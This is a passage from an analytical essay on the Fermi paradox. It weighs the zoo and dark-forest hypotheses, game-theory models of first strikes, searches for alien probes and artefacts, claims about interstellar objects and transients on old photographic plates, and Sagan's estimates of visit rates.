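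Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. We don't know roughly how often civilisations stay at home, though Hart's argument is usually told as if we did. Suppose that all 1,000 civilisations share the same p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance that all of them stay away is then 1/(N + 1), or about 1 in 1,000. That is small, but it is far larger than the 1 in 10³⁰¹ or so we would get by fixing p at its average value of one half. Most of the force of Hart's argument comes from assuming that we know how civilisations behave and that they behave independently.

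His argument survives in a weaker form, because a believer in many civilisations still has to name a plausible common cause.

### What could stop all of them

A physical limit would be the simplest common cause, since the same physical laws apply to every civilisation. Calculations of energy and travel time show no such limit for a small, slow probe. Wright and colleagues note that our own Voyager and Pioneer craft will travel the distance to the nearest stars in roughly 100,000 years, though they will lose power long before then. If a limit exists, it is probably on how long a machine can keep working, but nobody has found one.

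A shared danger might destroy every civilisation before it could travel. Hart thought it possible that one or two civilisations had blown themselves up, but implausible that every one of 10,000 had. Lane adds that all of them would have to be irrational to destroy themselves, and that a civilisation on several planets is much harder to destroy. He also rejects the explanation that artificial intelligence kills its makers, because the AI would then be a civilisation itself.

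Wright and colleagues describe a proposal that gamma-ray bursts, violent explosions of massive stars, used to sterilise large parts of the Galaxy roughly every 100 million years. The bursts have become rarer as star formation has slowed, so complex life might only recently have had a chance to develop everywhere. This would make Hart's coincidence less improbable. If civilisations could have started travelling only in the last 100 million years, the chance that a given one started too late to have reached us is 2 per cent for Hart's two-million-year crossing and 70 per cent for a crossing that takes 70 million years. However, Forgan (2016) points out in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* that a burst can sterilise planets only within a few thousand parsecs (roughly ten thousand light-years), and researchers dispute how effective it is even there. The proposal therefore makes visitors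 less likely but does not rule them out.

Life on Earth may have kept settlers away. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues mention a 1977 suggestion by Kuiper and Morris that Earth's biology might be incompatible with that of settlers. If living planets are dangerous or useless to outsiders, every civilisation might leave them alone without any agreement to do so. This is a decent explanation for why nobody settled Earth, but it gives no reason to avoid the rest of the Solar System, and machines would have little to fear from our microbes.

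Civilisations might also reach the same conclusion independently, as two mathematicians can find the same proof. But the reasoning would have to be nearly as compelling as a proof. An argument that interstellar probes are too risky, for example, will persuade cautious civilisations but not bold ones. The dark forest hypothesis is the best-known attempt to find an argument strong enough to persuade them all.

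The remaining candidate is that one civilisation, or a league of them, prevents all the others from coming.

### The zoo hypothesis

John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis in 1973 and considered several versions of it, which *Aliens on Earth* (2012) lists. Alien authorities might forbid all access to Earth, allow a few scientists to study us discreetly, or permit occasional meddling. Our whole ecosystem might also be an experiment. Every version requires those in charge to control trespassers and prevent accidental disclosures.

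According to Lane, Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis of 1987 assumes that advanced species value information above everything else. They would leave Earth alone because interference would spoil a unique source of it. This is a better explanation than the more popular idea that they are protecting a young civilisation. Earth had only microbes for most of its history, so a rule that protected only civilisations would have left the planet open to settlers for billions of years.

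The most prominent recent defence of the zoo hypothesis comes from Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch, who argued in 2024 that the answer to Fermi's question may be "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that civilisations have been very rare or absent. In 2026 Crawford still considered deliberate hiding the most plausible way to reconcile a Galaxy full of civilisations with our lack of evidence for them. But he accepted the objection of Wright and colleagues, since he saw no reason to expect many civilisations to follow the same rules for the zoo. He therefore concluded that civilisations are probably uncommon, most likely because one or more of the biological steps towards technology are very improbable. This is only a limited defence of the zoo hypothesis, which remains most credible if only a few civilisations have to follow the rules.

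Hart also objected that nobody had ever suggested a way to test the hypothesis. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) divides it into testable and untestable versions, and sets the untestable ones aside as a distraction. Crawford has since described a test that might work even if the keepers hide perfectly. Any civilisation that travels in space produces debris, and starlight pushes the smallest specks out of its planetary system. Some would drift into ours and settle in lunar soil, and the keepers might have no way to stop them. If astronomers found many specks of exotic alloy there, they would know that spacefaring civilisations had been common, which would rule out the "nothing" option. If they found none, the zoo would look less likely.

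### Who would enforce the rule?

Under the zoo hypothesis, a single ship or message from a dissenting civilisation would end Earth's isolation. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) calls the hypothesis a "soft" solution for this reason, and adds that control must pass from one civilisation to the next without a break. If control has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each million years, its chance of lasting a billion years is about 0.00004.

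Thomas Hair suggested in 2011 that the first civilisation could set the rules for all the others. If the times at which civilisations arise follow a bell curve, the first is an outlier and may have the Galaxy to itself for a very long time. Later civilisations would develop under its influence.

Forgan tested this idea with a simple simulation. He scattered civilisations around a ring between about 20,000 and 33,000 light-years from the centre of the Galaxy, and gave each a random arrival time and lifetime. A civilisation joined an older one's group if the older one's signals could reach its home planet before it arose and both lasted long enough to communicate. Otherwise it started a new group. Hair's idea requires a single group, which Forgan calls a Galactic Club.

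Forgan mostly found several groups, or "Galactic Cliques". When civilisations lasted 100,000 years and their arrival times were spread over about 100 million years, each civilisation formed its own group unless there were more than 300. When the spread was about a million years, the number of groups fell to around three, but only with more than 1,000 civilisations. In the runs with 500 civilisations, a single club formed only when the average lifetime exceeded about 250,000 years. He concluded that a club needs civilisations that last much longer than a million years and arise close together in time, whereas Hair's argument involves a long head start.

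The simulation is good evidence against a club that forms through an exchange of signals, but weaker evidence against a single ruler. Forgan reports that even one ancient, long-lived civilisation fails to unite the Galaxy. But he represented that case by drawing lifetimes from a wide range, which did not guarantee that the earliest civilisation would also be long-lived. The model produces cliques largely because leading civilisations die out. By Forgan's own rule, a first civilisation that never died out would reach every civilisation that arose more than 65,000 years after it, because no two points in his ring are more than 65,000 light-years apart.

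Civilisations might also hear the rules and not obey them. Forgan expects that any uniform policy would most likely be imposed by political or military means, perhaps against the wishes of other civilisations. The enforcer would need a local presence, which self-replicating probes could provide. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) argues that if such probes are possible, Earth could lie in the "zone of control" of just one civilisation. The rest of the Galaxy would then not need to follow the same rules.

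The best reply to the monocultural objection is that one civilisation controls the region, because then only that civilisation has to decide to leave Earth alone. It must get here first, hold on to the region, and be strong enough to turn others back. It must also keep the same policy for hundreds of millions of years. Hart's argument still applies here, because if the civilisation had changed its mind even once and settled Earth, we would not have evolved. Machines with fixed instructions might keep to a policy more steadily than a society would, but electronic computers have existed for less than a century, so nobody knows whether one could follow its instructions for that long.

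Some writers apply the zoo hypothesis to cases where no one is deliberately leaving a civilisation alone. In *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), a dominant civilisation in one simulation left a small one undisturbed because its own colonies had run out of colonisation attempts or suitable planets nearby. The paper treats this as support for the zoo hypothesis, but the result is closer to Landis's model, in which expansion stops and leaves gaps. Nobody in the simulation decided to protect the small civilisation, so nothing would prevent a later expansion from filling the gap.

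### The dark forest as a game

The dark forest hypothesis takes its name from a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, who compared the universe to a forest full of armed hunters. Each hunter moves silently and shoots anyone he finds, because he can't tell who is dangerous. Lane identifies three claims behind this picture. The first is that distance and difference make it impossible for civilisations to trust each other. The second is that a harmless civilisation can become dangerous very quickly, as ours did within about 300 years. The third is that whoever attacks first gains a decisive advantage.

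We can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out what follows from these claims. In the simplest version, two players, A and B, have found each other. Each must choose to hold or strike without knowing the other's choice, because news takes years to arrive. Survival is worth 100 points, destruction is worth 0, and striking subtracts 10 from a player's score. A strike on a civilisation that holds always destroys it. If both strike, each has an even chance of surviving. The table gives A's score first.

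| | B holds | B strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds | 100, 100 | 0, 90 |
| A strikes | 90, 0 | 40, 40 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Lane cites a 2020 analysis by Shehab Yasser for the claim that striking without warning is a Nash equilibrium. That is true in this table, because a player who expects an attack gets 40 by striking and nothing by holding. But both players holding is also an equilibrium, and it gives each of them 100, so the game doesn't force anyone to strike.

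The equilibrium the players reach depends on how much they fear each other. If A thinks that B will strike with probability m, holding is worth 100 × (1 − m) on average and striking is worth 90 − 50m. Striking is better when m is greater than 0.2, so A will hold only if it is more than 80 per cent confident that B will hold too. B can make the same calculation and start to worry that A is not confident enough to hold.

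*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) reviews sixteen analyses of whether to strike first, and several reach similar results. Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) found that war was the "risk-dominant" equilibrium in a model of the Cold War, meaning the safer choice for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to strike or hold. In the table above, such a player expects 65 points from striking and 50 from holding. They suggested that the same logic applies to first contact, since we could not talk to the other side, but said it "might be premature" to conclude that we ought to strike.

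The claim about sudden technological growth makes the case for striking much stronger. Suppose that if both hold today, each still faces a probability r of being destroyed by the other later. Mutual restraint is then worth only 100 × (1 − r). If r is above 10 per cent, striking is better whatever the other side does today, and war becomes the only equilibrium. Otto Kuusela and Debraj Roy (2024) found much the same in a more elaborate model, where a strong civilisation may attack if it expects another to overtake it and is unsure of the other's intentions. Their model assumes that attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target.

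### Why striking first might be a bad idea

Real attacks would take time to arrive. An attacker 100 light-years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and a weapon travelling at 0.1c needs another thousand years to get there, so the target has 1,100 years to develop after the light leaves it. If civilisations can become dangerous within 300 years, the target may have good defences by the time the weapon arrives, or colonies elsewhere that survive the attack and know they have an enemy. Rapid growth makes an early strike more tempting but less likely to work. A weapon travelling at nearly the speed of light would reduce the delay to about 200 years but need far more energy.

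The attacker must also worry about witnesses. According to Dam, Janne Korhonen argued in 2013 that an unprovoked attacker escapes punishment only if it identifies the target correctly, hits it, destroys it completely and provokes no response from anyone else. Even if it is 95 per cent sure of each of these four things, it has a 19 per cent chance of being punished. Adding this to the table, as a 19 per cent chance that a striker who survives the exchange is destroyed afterwards, raises the fear needed to justify a strike from 20 to 48 per cent.

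Dam extends this to witnesses of any kind. Ten of the sixteen analyses assume that the players know everybody who is involved, which no civilisation could know. In one of Dam's examples, a civilisation has found a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking it, so it should obviously strike back if nobody else interferes. If the civilisation looks two rounds beyond the first, striking is sure to remain the better choice only while the chance of interference is below about 45 per cent. Over 200 rounds, that limit falls to 4 per cent. These results don't favour holding back either, because unseen neighbours might help a civilisation that strikes or attack one that doesn't.

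The cost of attacking is a weaker objection. If many civilisations know about a dangerous newcomer, each would prefer that another one removed it. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, analyse this as one of several games drawn from Liu's books. According to Dam, they find that as the number of players grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − c/v, where c is the cost of the attack and v is the value of removing the newcomer. If the cost is a tenth of the value, the chance approaches 90 per cent. Waiting for others to act would protect the newcomer only if the cost of an attack were high compared with the value of survival, which it probably would not be for a civilisation with the energy of a star.

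The strongest objection is Lane's argument that a civilisation determined to kill potential rivals would have destroyed life on Earth long ago. If it cared only about its own safety, the easiest approach would be to send probes to living planets and destroy any life that might become dangerous, long before that life could fight back. Since no one has done this to Earth, Lane concludes that no ancient civilisation has followed the dark forest strategy to its logical end.

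That conclusion doesn't cover hunters who wait for signs of technology. If the trigger were our radio signals, which have been strong since about 1950, even an attack at the speed of light could have reached us by now only from within 38 light-years. Our survival is almost no evidence about hunters farther away than that. But waiting for technology would be oddly careless, because it would mean passing over targets that can't shoot back in favour of ones that might.

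The hypothesis does have one advantage over most explanations based on motive. Lane points out that it doesn't require every civilisation to behave alike, because a single hunter could silence the rest. Some would hide, and the hunter would remove those that didn't. The hunter would then be a common cause, provided it could reach the whole region whose silence we are trying to explain.

Civilisations could have reason to hide even if the strike-first argument is wrong. Noahpinion's *The dark forest hypothesis is absurd* objects that Liu's argument not only warns us to fear a genocidal civilisation but also makes it rational to become one. The warning alone is reason enough to stay quiet. But there is little evidence for such fear. The Conversation's *Is the universe really a 'dark forest' full of hostile aliens* (2024) notes that we would hear the same silence if other civilisations were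 too far away, we were listening in the wrong ways, or there were nobody to hear.

### Would anyone be watching?

These explanations differ widely on who is near Earth today. The dual-goals hypothesis adds another possibility, that hidden probes watch us for both information and safety.

| Explanation | Who has to cooperate | What it implies about Earth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of interest | Every civilisation, always | Nobody is near |
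| Self-destruction or natural catastrophe | Nobody, but it must reach every civilisation | Nobody is near |
| Living planets repel settlers | Nobody | Nobody on Earth, though neighbours are possible |
| Zoo or interdict | Everyone, or one power that excludes the rest | Somebody is probably watching from nearby |
| Dark forest, with civilisations in hiding | Nobody, if there is at least one hunter | Nobody is near, though some may study us by telescope |
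| Dark forest, with probes that kill early | Nobody | We should not be here |
| Dual-goals hypothesis | One civilisation, with all its probes | A hidden probe is probably here |

*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* similarly leaves three broad answers to Fermi's question if such probes are possible: other civilisations don't exist, they all die too young, or "their probes are watching us now".

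In principle, a zoo could exist with no one nearby if every civilisation obeyed the rule. But a rule that depends on universal obedience has the weakness that Hart identified, so a credible zoo needs guards nearby. A ship travelling at 0.1c crosses the last light-year of its journey in ten years. A guard post ten light-years from the Sun would not see it begin that light-year until ten years later, when the ship would already be arriving. To stop it, the keepers would need something stationed in the Solar System or very close to it.

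## Would we have noticed a visit?

A guard post in the Solar System would be a resident probe, and nobody has found one. We would almost certainly have missed a post a few metres across, so not finding one is very weak evidence that none exists. How strongly the lack of detections counts against visitors depends on the kind of visit.

### How strong is Fact A?

The table starts each of three claims about visitors at even odds, and uses rough guesses for the chance that we would know of no visitors if that claim were true.

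| Claim | Chance that we would know of nothing | Likelihood ratio against the claim | Its probability falls from 50% to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settlers live openly on Earth | One in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| A probe a few metres across is somewhere in the Solar System | 99.9% | 1.001 | 49.97% |
| Somebody visited Earth 50 million years ago and left | 99% | 1.01 | 49.7% |

We have found no sign of visitors, which almost rules out open settlement but barely lowers the probability of a probe or an ancient visit. Better estimates would change the exact probabilities but not this pattern.

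Fact A is therefore excellent evidence about settlers, but it is evidence about whether other civilisations exist only to the extent that we would expect them to settle here. Let s be the probability that, if others exist, some would be living openly on Earth now. The likelihood ratio in favour of our being alone is then about 1/(1 − s). Hart thought s was close to 1, which makes the ratio very large. Someone who puts s at 10 per cent, perhaps because colonies die out and leave planets empty for long periods, gets a ratio of only 1.1.

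Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, compare visitors who don't settle to humans, who can cross the Earth in days yet have left no obvious sign in most places. The comparison makes their case look slightly stronger than it is, because much of the empty area is ocean or ice. They consider the wider claim that there are no alien machines anywhere in the Solar System "quite uncertain".

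### Freitas's objection

Freitas made this case much earlier and in more detail. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, he reduced the argument to two claims, that other civilisations would probably be here if they existed, and that we would probably have seen them if they were here. He considered both unproved. Disputes about energy, travel time and motive mostly concern the first claim, but Freitas concentrated on the second.

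Freitas (1983), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System*, assumed a probe between one and ten metres across. That is large enough to carry an antenna for reporting home and to survive small meteorites for millions of years, but light enough to send. A sphere enclosing Pluto's orbit has a volume of about 260,000 cubic astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The best telescopes of the time might have detected a ten-metre object one unit away if it was motionless, as bright as a mirror and perfectly angled, so they had covered at most 4 cubic units, or one part in 65,000. Allowing for dark, moving or badly angled probes, Freitas put the share between one part in 100,000 and one part in 100 billion. Cameras good enough to show such a probe had covered less than 0.05 per cent of the Solar System's solid surface outside the Earth.

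Freitas also asked whether we would notice that self-replicating probes had come and gone. In his design, a probe that made ten copies would use about 100 million tonnes of material, enough to fill a crater a kilometre wide and 40 metres deep. It could finish within a thousand years and leave. Even if our Solar System had supplied the material for every probe in the Galaxy, they would have used about the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, and Freitas doubted that we could tell if one such asteroid were missing. This is a good reply to Tipler, whose argument depends on the machines being conspicuous or still here.

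Freitas concluded that the evidence rules out only "rapacious" civilisations, which would have taken the planets apart for raw material. He was right that hardly anyone had looked, but he went too far in calling the conclusion that we are alone "without foundation". In 1985 he added that no one can test these statements with probabilities, because there are no statistics on extraterrestrials. That is a sound objection to a proof, but if there is some chance that visitors would have settled openly, then by Bayes' rule an unsettled Earth is still some evidence against visits. Freitas also left the Earth out of his survey, although the evidence against visitors is best there.

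### How much of the Solar System have we searched?

*On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* turns Freitas's point into a formula. Start with even odds that a place contains an artefact, search a share x of it finely enough to see one, and find nothing. An artefact would have escaped with probability 1 − x, so

chance that the place is empty = 1 / (2 − x)

If the search cannot resolve anything as small as the probe, x is zero and the odds stay even. The table applies the formula to the paper's estimates of x for objects of one to ten metres. The Kuiper belt is a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and Lagrange points are places where the gravity of two bodies lets a craft hold its position with little fuel.

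| Place | Share searched finely enough | Chance that it is empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 70% to 100% | 77% to 100% |
| Moon | Up to 50% | Up to 67% |
| Mars | Up to 10% | Up to 53% |
| Asteroid belt, Kuiper belt, Lagrange points | At most 0.1% | 50% |

Even odds that each place contains an artefact are very generous. Anyone who assumed them independently for all six places would start out 98 per cent sure that at least one contained something. The table is more useful for showing how little the searches have changed the odds anywhere beyond the Moon.

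The figure for the Moon is also optimistic, because it counts all the ground that a camera has photographed, whether or not anyone has studied the pictures. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can show details half a metre across, including the Apollo landers and the astronauts' tracks. Paul Davies and Robert Wagner proposed in 2013 that volunteers search its images for artefacts, and researchers have since trained software that can pick out the Apollo 15 site. However, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, report that nobody has systematically searched the whole collection. A ten-metre machine would also be hard to recognise, because from orbit it looks much like a boulder of the same size. Some researchers have singled out angular structures in Paracelsus C, a crater on the far side, for further study. Vidal and colleagues regard ordinary geology as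 the main explanation and warn that people readily see familiar shapes in random terrain.

Elsewhere the pictures are too coarse. According to the same review, spacecraft have mapped about 1 per cent of Mars at a resolution of one metre, Mercury at 250 metres, and the moons of Uranus at about ten kilometres.

Benford has argued for looking at objects that share the Earth's path around the Sun and come close to us every year. Some follow horseshoe orbits, in which they drift towards the Earth, turn back when its gravity changes their orbit, and travel nearly all the way round to approach it from the other side. A probe in such an orbit would get repeated close views of us using very little fuel, and would look like an asteroid. Vidal and colleagues suggest checking known asteroids of this kind, such as 2010 SO16, for metal surfaces or signs of a light sail. Benford has also proposed a version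 of the Drake equation for artefacts, including machines that stopped working long ago.

All of these searches assume a probe at least a metre across. They would have missed one as small as Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram payload.

### How long would traces last?

Gavin Schmidt and Adam Frank asked whether we could detect an industrial civilisation that had existed on Earth long before us, an idea they called the Silurian hypothesis. According to Vidal and colleagues, Schmidt and Frank concluded that we would be unlikely to find artefacts or fossils of a species that lived more than 4 million years ago, because weathering and the movement of the Earth's plates destroy them. All the pollution of our industrial age would fit into about a centimetre of sediment.

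Some chemical traces last longer. Schmidt and Frank suggested looking for plutonium-244 and curium-247, which decay over millions of years. After 50 million years, about 65 per cent of the plutonium and 11 per cent of the curium would remain. Geologists can also recognise a very old nuclear reactor. In 1972, French scientists noticed that uranium from Oklo in Gabon contained too little uranium-235, as if somebody had already used it as fuel. The deposit turned out to contain the remains of a natural reactor that ran nearly 2 billion years ago, when uranium everywhere was rich enough in that isotope to sustain a chain reaction. A much younger reactor could not have been natural, so finding one would suggest that somebody built it.

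These methods would detect industrial activity, but not a crew that landed for a year or a probe that crashed. It is therefore easy to believe in an unknown visit 50 million years ago but hard to test for one.

The Moon preserves things much better because it has no air, running water or moving plates. Micrometeorites wear its rocks down by only about a millimetre every million years, so a solid metal object could last for tens of millions of years unless a larger impact destroyed or buried it. If a complete search of the half-metre-resolution photographs could detect nine out of ten landers and found none, the likelihood ratio against an ancient lander would be 10, far more than any search on Earth could provide.

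Anyone who found an old artefact would still have to work out who made it. *Prior Indigenous Technological Species* (2017) raises the possibility that an earlier technological species arose on Earth or elsewhere in the Solar System and died out. Isotopes could show whether the material formed around another star, but copies that a self-replicating probe built from our asteroids would look local.

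### 'Oumuamua and 3I/ATLAS

Astronomers have found three interstellar objects passing through the Solar System, and any of them could in principle be a probe. The first, 'Oumuamua, passed in 2017. It seemed elongated and had no apparent coma, the cloud of gas and dust around an active comet, yet it accelerated slightly in a way gravity could not explain. Shmuel Bialy and Avi Loeb suggested in 2018 that sunlight might be pushing a thin artificial sail. Loeb later proposed that it could be debris from a huge structure. Other astronomers offered natural explanations, such as gas escaping unseen, and the object is now too far away to collect more data.

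'Oumuamua's unexplained acceleration is weak evidence that it was manufactured, because astronomers have since identified "dark comets" within the Solar System that also accelerate in ways gravity can't explain. Loeb replies that one of these matches Venera 2, a Soviet spacecraft, so some of the others might be artificial too. That shows how easily we could mistake a spacecraft for a comet, but not that 'Oumuamua was a spacecraft.

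Astronomers discovered the third known interstellar object, 3I/ATLAS, on 1 July 2025, early enough to organise proper searches. It looked like a fairly typical comet, with a coma and a nucleus that was not elongated. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) describes a radio search on 18 December 2025, the day before the object's closest approach to Earth. The search found 471,198 narrowband signals. The team discarded those that also appeared when the telescope pointed elsewhere, and the remaining nine proved to be human interference. The search would have detected a steady transmitter of 0.1 watts, a tenth of the power of a mobile phone.

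Li, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST*, used China's 500-metre telescope on four dates between October 2025 and January 2026 and lowered the limit on transmitter power to about 0.003 watts. *Periodic Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) reports that searches with the Allen Telescope Array in California and MeerKAT in South Africa found no credible signals either. These limits apply only to a transmitter that radiates in all directions, on the dates and at the frequencies that the telescopes covered. A probe that was silent, or that beamed its reports away from us, would have escaped detection. The comet-like behaviour of 3I/ATLAS is better evidence that it was natural.

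### Flashes on old photographs

The most concrete claim that we have already recorded alien artefacts comes from a photograph taken in 1950, seven years before the first artificial satellite. It was one of the glass plates on which the Palomar Observatory in California surveyed the sky in the 1950s. In *Exploring nine simultaneously occurring transients on April 12th 1950* (2021), Beatriz Villarroel and her colleagues reported nine star-like points in a small patch of the plate. The points do not appear on plates exposed half an hour earlier and six days later, or in modern images. The team thought that unknown contamination might have marked the plate. If not, the points might be sunlight glinting off objects in high orbits around the Earth.

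Hambly and Blair (2024), in *On the nature of apparent transient sources*, examined the other images on that plate. Their software classified about 45,000 images as stars, 27,000 as galaxies and 8,000, including the nine, as probably spurious. The plate covers about six degrees by six, so if the spurious marks were spread evenly, a square ten arcminutes wide (a third of the width of the Moon) would contain about six, and finding nine is not remarkable.

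Villarroel's group then examined a sample of about 107,000 marks and found roughly 30 per cent fewer than expected in the part of the sky where the Earth's shadow would cover an object 42,000 kilometres up. They put the deficit at 7.6 standard deviations, which would all but rule out chance. The test is clever because the Earth's shadow would stop an object from glinting but would not affect flaws in the plates. They also reported a link between the marks and the dates of nuclear tests and UAP sightings.

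Watters, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, found no deficit in the most carefully vetted set of about 5,400 marks. They traced the link with nuclear tests almost entirely to the telescope's observing schedule. Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues (2026), in *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, replied that the smaller set covers the sky unevenly, and that even a real deficit should show up in it at only about 1.6 standard deviations. Their reply is fair, because a sample too small to reveal the effect can't refute it.

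The figure of 7.6 is probably still too high. It was 22 before the group allowed for where the telescope had pointed, so the result depends heavily on how they model the survey. At that height the Earth's shadow is roughly 15 degrees wide, less than three plates across, so the test relies on the limited number of plates that pointed into it. If some plates have more flaws than others, marks on the same plate are not independent, and the 107,000 marks count as far fewer independent observations. The group itself estimates that up to two thirds of the sample may be false positives.

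More recent work looks at individual marks. Busko (2026), in *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates*, found that marks on old plates show the same lopsided smear that a telescope's optics give to stars away from the centre of the view. Flaws in a plate would not naturally have this smear, so it is the best evidence so far that some of the marks are real flashes, though Busko accepts that it does not establish what produced the light. Yang and Villarroel (2026), in *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates*, report that all nine points are on the original 1950 plate, with sharper edges than the stars. The examiner thought flaws were a reasonable explanation, especially as the points lie in a corner of the plate, where flaws are more common. Yang and Villarroel argue that very short flashes would look the same, and conclude that a microscope can't show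 which they are.

An earlier search had a similar outcome. From 1974, astronomers spent two decades looking for flashes from gamma-ray bursts in archives that held about 910,000 photographic plates. Watters and colleagues report that they found ten serious candidates, but no one could prove or exclude any of them.

Any objects that high would stay in orbit for millions of years, so most should still be there. Villarroel and colleagues say that glints from them would now be difficult to distinguish from those of our own satellites and debris. Yang and Villarroel propose a cleaner test, in which two telescopes at least 100 kilometres apart photograph the same field at the same moment. A real flash would appear in both pictures, and the shift in its position between them would give its distance. Until someone does this, the plates are weak evidence for artefacts, because flaws and natural flashes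 could account for most or all of the marks.

### How much have we listened to?

Radio silence bears mainly on whether anyone is out there, and it is weaker evidence than many people assume. In 2018, Wright, Kanodia and Lubar calculated what share of the possible signals astronomers had searched for. They considered transmitters at least as powerful as Arecibo's planetary radar, within about 33,000 light-years, at frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, with signals that repeat at least once a year. The searches they added up covered 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of these possibilities, the same share as a small pool of water (about 8,000 litres) is of Earth's oceans. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) describes a 2010 estimate that ranged from 5 × 10⁻²⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, depending on how long a transmitter lasts.

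Progress since then has been slow by this measure. Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, plan to search the point in the sky opposite the Sun. Observers in that direction would see the Earth crossing the Sun's face and might choose that moment to send a signal. The survey would take about four years and cover at most 3 × 10⁻²⁰ of the search space, or half a per cent of the 2018 total. It could also detect a probe inside the Solar System transmitting from that direction.

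The fractions are tiny partly because of how the researchers set the boundaries of the search space. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that the calculation gives every part of that space equal weight, although much of it may have little or no chance of containing a signal. Zuckerman points out that ordinary radio surveys of the sky have probably covered more of the relevant range, out to about 650 light-years, than all the dedicated searches combined. He still thinks it is too early to use these surveys to set a limit on the number of civilisations nearby, because they cover only a small part of the radio spectrum.

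## How do these guesses become a probability, and why is the range so wide?

Nobody has enough evidence to measure the probability of a visit directly, so writers multiply guesses about how many civilisations exist, how many ships they send and how many of those ships come here. The astronomer Carl Sagan did this twice, ten years apart, and reached opposite conclusions.

### Sagan's launch calculation

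Sagan (1973), in *The Cosmic Connection*, wanted to test the idea that some UFOs are spacecraft from other stars. He introduced his method by testing Santa Claus, who would need three years to spend one second in each of 100 million homes. The version for spacecraft has four steps:

1. The Drake equation, with Sagan's guesses, makes N about a tenth of the average lifetime of a civilisation in years. A lifetime of ten million years gives a million civilisations.
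2. If each launches Q ships a year, and each ship visits one place, a million × Q ships arrive somewhere every year.
3. The Galaxy has about ten billion places worth visiting, so each place receives Q/10,000 visits a year.
4. For Earth to receive one visit a year, Q must be 10,000. The civilisations together must launch ten billion ships a year.

The arithmetic is correct. Sagan thought 10,000 launches a year was probably too many to expect, but that depends on the civilisation launching them. Ten thousand 1,000-tonne ships at 0.1c would carry less kinetic energy than a billionth of the Sun's yearly output. Sagan also cited the physicist Hong-Yee Chiu, who assumed more than one visit a year and calculated that the ships would have used up all the metal in half a million stars. Sagan's own launch rate would need far less metal. Ten billion ships a year for ten billion years, each with the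 mass of an Apollo capsule (about six tonnes), would use about a tenth of the mass of the Earth. Chiu must have assumed far more visits, much heavier ships, or both.

The result depends more on the assumption that ships choose their targets evenly. If they went only to planets with life, and the Galaxy had a million such planets, one launch a year from each civilisation would give Earth one visit a year.

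Sagan considered whether Earth's new technology might attract special attention. He replied that news of it had travelled only some tens of light-years, which is a good answer. He also argued that if civilisations are common, one more is nothing special, just as the world's anthropologists don't all rush to the Andaman Islands when somebody there invents the fish net. This second argument fits badly with his own figures. A million civilisations that each last ten million years must appear at a rate of one every ten years, so only about ten in the Galaxy would be in their first century of technology. Earth's oxygen could also have attracted visitors long before there was technology here.

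The calculation also leaves out visitors who stay. On average,

number of visitors present = arrivals per year × years each one stays

If each of Sagan's civilisations launched one ship a year, a ship would reach Earth only once in 10,000 years. But if each arriving ship left behind a probe that worked for a million years, about 100 probes would be here now. Sagan's calculation is therefore good evidence against frequent visits but almost none against a resident probe.

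Sagan had used the same method earlier in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963). He again assumed a million civilisations, but had each launch only one ship a year and spread the visits over all 100 billion stars. An average star would then be visited once every 100,000 years. He supposed that travellers would return more often to planets with intelligent life, perhaps every 10,000 years. He concluded that other civilisations had possibly visited Earth about 10,000 times, and that they might keep an automatic base in the Solar System, for example on the Moon. This is compatible with his 1973 calculation, although the two seem to reach opposite conclusions, because in 1963 he asked whether anyone had ever visited and in 1973 whether someone visits every year.

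### Ranges instead of single guesses

Both of Sagan's calculations use a single best guess for each quantity. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this is why the absence of other civilisations looks paradoxical.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses an invented example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. All we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best single guess of 0.1 for each, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, and repeats this many times, 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies are empty.

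The average number of civilisations is 100 either way, but in the second case a minority of galaxies with thousands of civilisations raise the average. The typical galaxy has about nine civilisations, because several of the nine factors can easily turn out small together, which makes their product tiny.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the Drake equation. They gave most factors a range in which every order of magnitude (every factor of ten) is equally likely:

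| Factor | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
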